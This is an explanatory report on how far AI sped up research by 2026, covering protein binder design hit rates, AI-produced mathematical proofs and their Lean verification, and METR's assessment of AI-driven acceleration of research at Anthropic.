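RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, works somewhat like an image generator. Its developers added random noise to known protein structures and trained a neural network to remove it. To design a protein that binds a target, the software starts with randomly placed points beside the target and removes noise step by step to produce a plausible protein backbone. A second network, ProteinMPNN, chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and AlphaFold2 checks the result.

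BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, uses AlphaFold2 for the design itself. It starts with a rough sequence, predicts how the protein would sit on the target, and calculates which sequence changes would improve the predicted fit. After repeating this many times, it redesigns the parts that do not touch the target and filters the results. The designer doesn't need to generate a huge set of backbones first.

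Later systems combine more of these steps. BoltzGen, an open model that Hannes Stärk and colleagues released in October 2025, both predicts structures and designs binders. Chai-2, which Chai Discovery presented in June 2025, designs antibodies as well as smaller proteins. Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops, whose shapes are difficult to predict.

### A thousand tests or six

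The hit rate is the share of tested designs that work by a stated criterion. If each design works with probability *h*, independently of the others, then:

**average number of tests per hit = 1 / *h***

The chance of at least one hit in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, the same formula as for flagged papers.

A designer needs 1,000 tests on average for each hit when the hit rate is 0.1%, and about six when it is 16%. If she runs only that many tests, she has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, she would need about 3,000 tests at 0.1% and 18 at 16%.

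A scientist can make and measure 18 proteins one by one on a single laboratory plate, but she needs a pooled screen for 3,000. Working with the smaller number saves time mainly because she avoids the large screen and needs fewer rounds of experiments. Testing 99% fewer proteins does not save 99% of the time, because a laboratory can grow thousands of designs in parallel.

The independence assumption fails in practice because some targets are much harder than others. Chai Discovery reported a 16% hit rate for antibodies, testing up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. If every design had the same 16% chance, 20 designs would produce at least one hit for 97% of targets, but the company found hits for only 50%. A designer with a difficult target may fail even after testing far more than 18 designs.

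### Measured hit rates

Before generative models, few designed proteins bound their targets. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (2022), Longxing Cao and colleagues tested at least 15,000 designs for each target, and generally fewer than 1% bound. Better filtering raised success rates before better generation did. In 2023, Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues reported a nearly tenfold increase from checking designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar predictor.

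In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Joseph Watson and colleagues (2023) tested 95 designs for each of five targets and found binders for all five. The overall hit rate was 19%, roughly a hundred times that of the laboratory's earlier method on the same targets. Some of that gain came from filtering the designs rather than from RFdiffusion itself.

The best independent check is an open competition run in 2024 by Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins for other designers. Anyone could submit designs for proteins that bind EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers. In the first round, the company made and measured about 200 designs and found five binders. In the second, it tried to make 400, produced 378, and found 53 binders. The increase doesn't show how much better software helped, because entrants used many different methods and could learn from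 the first round. The strongest binder in the second round was a modified version of an existing antibody rather than an entirely new protein.

| Designs | Year | Targets | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, small proteins | 2022 | 12 | Binding in a yeast screen | Generally below 1% | Developers |
| RFdiffusion, small proteins | 2023 | 5 | At least half the signal of a known binder, at 10 micromolar | 19% | Developers |
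| Adaptyv competition, first round | 2024 | 1 | Measurable binding | About 2.5% | Adaptyv Bio |
| Adaptyv competition, second round | 2024 | 1 | Measurable binding | 13% | Adaptyv Bio |
| BindCraft, small proteins | 2025 | 12 | Measurable binding | 10% to 100%, average 46% | Developers and partners |
| Chai-2, antibodies and nanobodies | 2025 | 52 | Measurable binding | 16% | Reported by the developer |

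The systems in the table can't be ranked against each other because their targets and criteria differ. A binder that works at 10 micromolar is weak, and many antibody drugs bind at concentrations at least a thousand times lower. Developers also choose their own targets, and several in the table are popular ones with plenty of structural data. Adaptyv's lower figures don't show that the developers' figures are wrong, since they come from a single target and entrants of widely varying skill, but they do show that access to the same public tools doesn't guarantee a 46% hit rate.

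BoltzGen's developers ran a harder test, using nine targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure. They tested 15 or fewer designs of each type per target and obtained binders that worked at nanomolar concentrations for two thirds of the targets. The share of targets with a usable binder is probably more informative than the average hit rate for someone starting a project, since they usually have one target in mind.

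All these figures predate 2026, and newer models may do better. But even the older figures are far above the rates designers worked with in 2020, and several laboratories have seen the improvement. The evidence for a real task speedup is therefore stronger for protein design than for automated materials discovery.

### How much shorter the whole cycle is

Chai Discovery reported going from design to laboratory results in less than two weeks. No study in the table timed a comparable project with and without AI, so the following estimate uses assumed times and is only an illustration. It considers a designer whose target already has a known structure. Before AI, she needs two rounds, the second to strengthen weak binders from the first, whereas with AI she needs only one small round.

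| Step | Before AI, two rounds | With AI, one round |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and filtering candidates | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Ordering DNA | 8 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Expressing and screening | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Measuring the best binders | 2 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| **Total** | **24 weeks** | **4 weeks** |

On these assumptions she finds a binder six times faster, though faster computing contributes relatively little. If the computer had generated and filtered the old designs instantly but those designs had succeeded no more often, she would have saved six weeks, for a speedup of 1.3. If each round of design had still taken three weeks but the hit rate had risen, she would have finished in six weeks, for a speedup of 4. If half the targets need a second four-week round even with AI, the average time rises from four weeks to six and the speedup falls from 6 to 4.

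Making a binder is an early step in developing a useful treatment. The protein may attach to the virus without stopping it from entering cells. It may also stick to healthy tissue, clump together in storage or provoke an immune reaction. The designer has to test for each of these problems, show in animals that the protein is safe at the intended dose, and find a way to manufacture it consistently. A faster design cycle helps her replace a failed candidate, but it does not shorten animal studies.

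If this later work takes another 132 weeks, or about two and a half years, before any clinical trial, the whole project shrinks from 156 weeks to 136. In the bottleneck formula, *p* is 0.15 and *s* is 6, which gives a research speedup of 1.15. Even finding a binder instantly would raise the speedup only to 1.18.

The gain is larger if nobody had solved the target's structure. If solving it experimentally would have taken a year and a prediction is good enough to replace that experiment, the project takes 136 weeks instead of 208, a speedup of 1.5. The scientist might still want an experimental structure to confirm how the binder attaches, but she could often solve it while other tests are under way.

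The formula assumes that the later work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. With many binders to choose from, a designer can discard those that look unstable or hard to manufacture before spending months on them. Avoiding even one failed animal study this way could save more time than the faster design cycle did. The hit rates above do not measure this benefit, because they count any design that binds as a success.

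## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the work of proving a theorem is reading, reasoning, calculating and writing, so the share *p* in the bottleneck formula is close to 1. Mathematicians don't have to wait for DNA to arrive or cells to grow, as protein designers do. Partly for that reason, AI has changed mathematics faster than it has changed the laboratory sciences. In 2024 the best systems could solve competition problems for teenagers. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the subject.

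### From competition problems to open conjectures

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the software took up to three days on some. A year later several AI models solved five of the six, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the tipping point. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's entry was a general-purpose model rather than software built for mathematics. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so success at them did not show that AI could do research.

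The next widely publicised claim came in October 2025, when OpenAI staff wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard online list of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Finding a forgotten proof is still useful. Bloom's site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

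Genuine solutions followed within months. By late March 2026, AI tools had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, some with almost no human involvement, according to *AI for mathematics* (2026). On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about a question Erdős posed in 1946: given some number of points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified the disproof.

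In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a harder test in which leading mathematicians contribute research-level questions from their own specialities. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. For a second round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers from four AI systems. Between them, the systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems, according to Johnson in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

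In August, OpenAI published results on ten open problems of wider interest. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers.

### How a model finds a proof and how others check it

Someone gives the model a precise statement of the problem. The model drafts an argument, looks for gaps, and repairs the draft or starts again. Developers can run many attempts in parallel and keep any that succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, by the same formula as for protein designs. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same steps.

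Parallel attempts help only if someone can tell the good drafts from the bad. In this example, about 297 of the 300 drafts are wrong, and a specialist who needed a week to read each one would take almost six years to read them all. If the model writes its drafts for a proof assistant such as Lean, a computer can reject the faulty ones. Developers can use the same checks in training, so that a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person marking its answers. Biologists have no equivalent, because they can find out whether a drug candidate works only by testing it.

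A proof that passes Lean can still mislead its readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors?
3. Does it prove that exact statement, without quietly redefining a term?
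4. Does it avoid exploiting a bug in the kernel, the small core program that checks each step?

The hardest part of checking a Lean proof is often confirming that its formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot that mistake in a two-line statement. But the company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the meaning of its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

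Checking can also require a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. This is still faster and less expensive than months of refereeing.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, all from an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems, or 9.3% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed, and special cases of another 27%. In August, AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems (6%) in FrontierMath, a public benchmark, though Understanding AI notes that these three were among the less interesting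 ones.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures.

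To calculate the speedup, three hours should be compared with the time mathematicians would have needed to solve the problem from October 2026 onwards, which nobody knows. The decades for which a problem stood open are the wrong measure, because nobody works on one problem continuously for decades, and many people try a famous problem for a few months and give up.

One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing region. The standard estimate of how many primes there are up to *x* is therefore off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with *x*^(1/2) if the hypothesis is true. When *x* is 10¹⁶, those limits are about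 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. Leech and colleagues note that this proof took much more than the usual three hours. The accompanying Lean proof has a formal statement of only nine lines.

Other results were less secure when they appeared. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relied on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would have undermined it. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. By October 10, it had also repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider that normal for research at this level.

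About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code did not always cover the main result. Buzzard found that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard stressed in November that nobody had yet systematically run his tests on many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

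### The Riemann hypothesis and two other famous problems

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by one of its models, that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The result is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The other half of the problem, which concerns the smallest possible mass of the theory's particles, was still open late that month.

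On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He had guided the model through months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI had used single prompts. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, because his attempts to have Claude write a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages.

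Other mathematicians began checking the code within hours. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it shortly before noon that day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes a fuller check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By November 21 he had compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel also accepted it. The same day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the library's existing statement of the hypothesis.

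On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. The next day, it passed Rubinstein's checks with six different kernels.

In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Under the conjecture, every space that can be stretched continuously into the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that have no such smooth match. Lean has checked the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

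### Thirty-two of the top hundred problems

To measure the overall pace, Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). He found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for one year was four.

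Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year. The multiple depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline:

| Problems counted | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, against the best earlier year | 4 a year | 64 a year | 16 |
| Top 100, against the 1992–2025 average | At most 0.9 a year | 64 a year | At least 70 |
| Top 300, djbinder's extrapolation | 25 years of progress | The same in 6 months | 50 |

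The last row comes from Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), which summarises djbinder's analysis. All three multiples exceed the tenfold benchmark. For this one kind of progress, mathematics achieved in months what would have taken decades at its earlier pace.

The results look similar under a different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), in which language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs of 90 of those 500. Counterexamples can be easier to find than general proofs, but they made up only a fifth of AI results among djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

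Both rankings, however, list well-known questions, which AI companies deliberately targeted, so the count measures progress where the companies concentrated their effort. Mathematicians also invent definitions, build theories and work out which questions are worth asking, and much of their daily work involves small results that never make any list. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an analysis from August, suggests counting solutions to problems on older lists, such as the 23 that David Hilbert compiled in 1900, though it calls this measure crude. Companies cannot influence which problems are on those lists, but they can still choose to work on them.

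The pace also depends on a backlog of problems that built up over decades. At 64 a year, the other 68 problems in the top 100 would last about 13 months. Those problems may be harder, and new ones will replace them, but a new problem usually takes years to become famous. Terence Tao (2026), one of the best-known living mathematicians, warned in September that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He argues that most of the new problems anyone could pose, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, would teach mathematicians nothing. The pace may therefore not last, even if the models keep improving.

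### Are mathematicians themselves working faster?

Of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88, and people working without AI resolved seven. This total cannot be converted into a speedup for a person. An AI company that sends 4,000 prompts to its own model has not made any mathematician faster, and the 88 include cases as different as a one-prompt proof and Alpöge's months of guidance.

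By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These disclosures don't show whether the work went faster, and an increase in papers per author seems to explain only part of the 2026 jump in mathematics submissions.

No trial like METR's appears to have timed mathematicians with and without AI, so the evidence comes from individual cases such as Rubinstein's. Working with three AI systems, he produced a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof by November 21, one day after the announcement, and expanded it to 265 pages by the next day. Few people could write that much technical mathematics in two days unaided. But the guide is a working draft that reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

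AI can also speed up refereeing. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil thought it looked good so far. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives this sequence of events. If the objections hold, AI helped readers find in hours problems that months of expert reading had missed, although posting the draft publicly also brought in many more readers.

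Other mathematicians have lost time. If reading each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took a week, one person would need almost 14 years to read them all. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which opposes a Caltech event where participants prompt AI to solve research problems, says that mathematicians have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit AI results without pay or credit. It also mentions harm to people who were close to proving the same results. Months of work can lose much of their value when a company publishes first, and measures of hours saved would not include that loss.

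The reading time depends partly on how well the proofs are written. theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed another writer's complaint that most of the October papers were hard even for experts to read. The same writer noted that a colleague had asked Claude for a clearer version of one proof and got it, so AI may also reduce some of the reading time it creates.

### Solving problems and understanding the solutions

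On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the companies' race to use famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics. They see solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians have usually had to develop new ideas to settle a great conjecture, and those ideas have often mattered more than the answer, but a proof that nobody understands can settle a conjecture without giving mathematicians such ideas.

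Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the point of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the Lean code for the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all". Tao compared the proof with two other AI-assisted results announced the same day and ranked it last for how well people had understood it, because it existed only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years, according to Torres. If he is right, understanding is now the slowest step. Alpöge and Claude found the proof in months and others verified it in a day, but mathematicians who want to use its methods on other problems still have to wait.

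Others are more enthusiastic. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard said he was extremely excited and compared many of his colleagues' reactions to grief. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer found that a technique he had long relied on appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". If the model can connect distant areas like this, people who read its proofs could get new ideas from them.

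Aaronson has argued for both sides. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) criticised a group that had condemned the October release partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find uses for them. He thinks this is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are willing to leave the understanding to AI as well. If they are, the medallists' objection would be somewhat weaker for practical purposes, because one model could apply another's proof without anyone following it. The objection would still stand for those who value mathematics because people understand it.

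Lean cannot settle whether a written explanation is right. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, so a reader could study the written argument closely without learning why the checked proof works. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they warn that rushing it could do lasting damage. Badly chosen definitions would be hard to replace once thousands of later proofs depended on them.

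Mathematicians have not agreed on who deserves credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people, but OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The October manuscripts cite 9,399 human authors, according to DePue's *Cited by AGI*. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and says it will fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the major AI results.

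## AI research inside AI companies

Like mathematics, research at an AI company happens mostly on a computer. Researchers write code, test ideas on small models, study the results and then train a large model. But every test uses scarce chips, and a large training run can take months.

Any speedup from AI should appear early in AI companies' own research, because the work is mostly software and staff can use models their company has not yet released. Faster progress also gives them better tools for the next round of research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that in some economic models, automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. AI developers therefore track this acceleration more closely than speedups in other sciences.

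### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR, which also ran the developer trials, asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models).

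METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), and METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

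### Turning benchmark scores into a speedup

The public part of the evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100%. An index of this kind estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, usually with a formula such as:

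**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because harder benchmarks have a higher *D*, the index can keep rising after models have mastered the easy ones.

Analysts then plot each model's capability against its date and fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones:

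**speedup in progress = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line**

If the best model gained 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year. This speedup describes a company's pace of progress, so it is closer to making more progress in the same time than to finishing any one project sooner.

| Analysis | Speedup in progress |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
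| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 |

Anthropic progressed an estimated 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much.

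The scale is a problem because capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. In the example above, if each point gained in the second year represents half as much real improvement as a point in the first, the models keep the same order, but the second year's gain shrinks from 19 points to 9.5 and the acceleration disappears. According to Brinsa, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published scores therefore suggest some acceleration but can't establish a doubling.

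The results also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* repeats its analyses with different sets, such as only the models that beat all earlier ones or only the main numbered releases. METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, dated by when most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that argument harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

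METR offers two explanations for why the ratio across all developers, 1.4, is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which raises its ratio even if its recent progress is measured accurately.

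The 1.4 figure is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind individually, because it pools their models with everyone else's and does not separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR's assessment used internal data from Anthropic alone, so it can't show whether the other two companies have sped up by a similar amount. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has said he supports giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Such access would make a comparable study of OpenAI possible.

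All of these figures concern tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress may not have accelerated on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. One such task is deciding which research question is worth a month of computing power. Anthropic's models are also reaching the maximum scores on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes their latest gains harder to measure.

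### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace could have causes other than AI, such as more staff, more chips or a good idea. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which rules out one of the main alternatives. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

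If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The effect compared with having no AI could be larger, because staff already used chatbots and some coding tools during the baseline period. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic employees disagreed about the share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Another said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas.

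METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said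 many of its conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes deep access for outside evaluators as the company's answer to this problem, because the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. This arrangement is much better than that of the withdrawn materials study, where nobody outside could confirm that the company or the data existed. METR saw the records, and Anthropic has confirmed that it did. Still, METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Until someone else sees the same evidence, the inference from an uncertain index to "about twice as fast" depends largely on METR's judgement.

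### The August risk report and the threshold

Anthropic published its own estimate in August 2026, in a regular report on the risks of its models. The public version said that AI had produced a significant speedup, but not yet a twofold one. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

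METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the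 assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had done so. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so Anthropic and METR still differ on how much has already happened. They also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate, so a company can double a slow average without doubling its previous best pace.

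### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's employees report much larger speedups in their own work.

| When | Who answered | Estimated personal speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Heavy users of Claude | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 employees | Median about 4 |
| October 2026 | Employees voting with emoji on Slack | Average about 12 |

The first row comes from an Anthropic system card, the technical document published with a model, as quoted in *wunan's shortform*. The mean exceeds the median because some people gave very high estimates. VibeCodeHQ reports the March poll. METR itself described the October votes as very loose evidence. The three groups and their questions differed, so the table can't show how quickly the real benefit grew, although better models must explain some of the increase.

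METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own finding that people are poor at judging AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options.

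Counts of code do not rely on self-report. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that the amount of code its engineers shipped per person each quarter reached 2.5 times the 2021–2025 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025.

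Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI-written code tends to be longer, and some of it is low-value code that nobody would have written by hand.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He supposes that before AI, researchers spent half of their time on code and half on other work, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If they now produce *M* times as much code and no more of anything else, their total output rises by:

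**labour speedup = M^0.5**

With *M* = 8, that comes to about 2.8. The labour speedup is how many times faster everyone would have to do all of their work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it.

The bottleneck formula would give at most 2 here. Kwa's figure is higher because he assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of spending days deciding which one to run. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, the amount of useful code could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that code can replace some of the other work, that much of the new code is of little use, or both.

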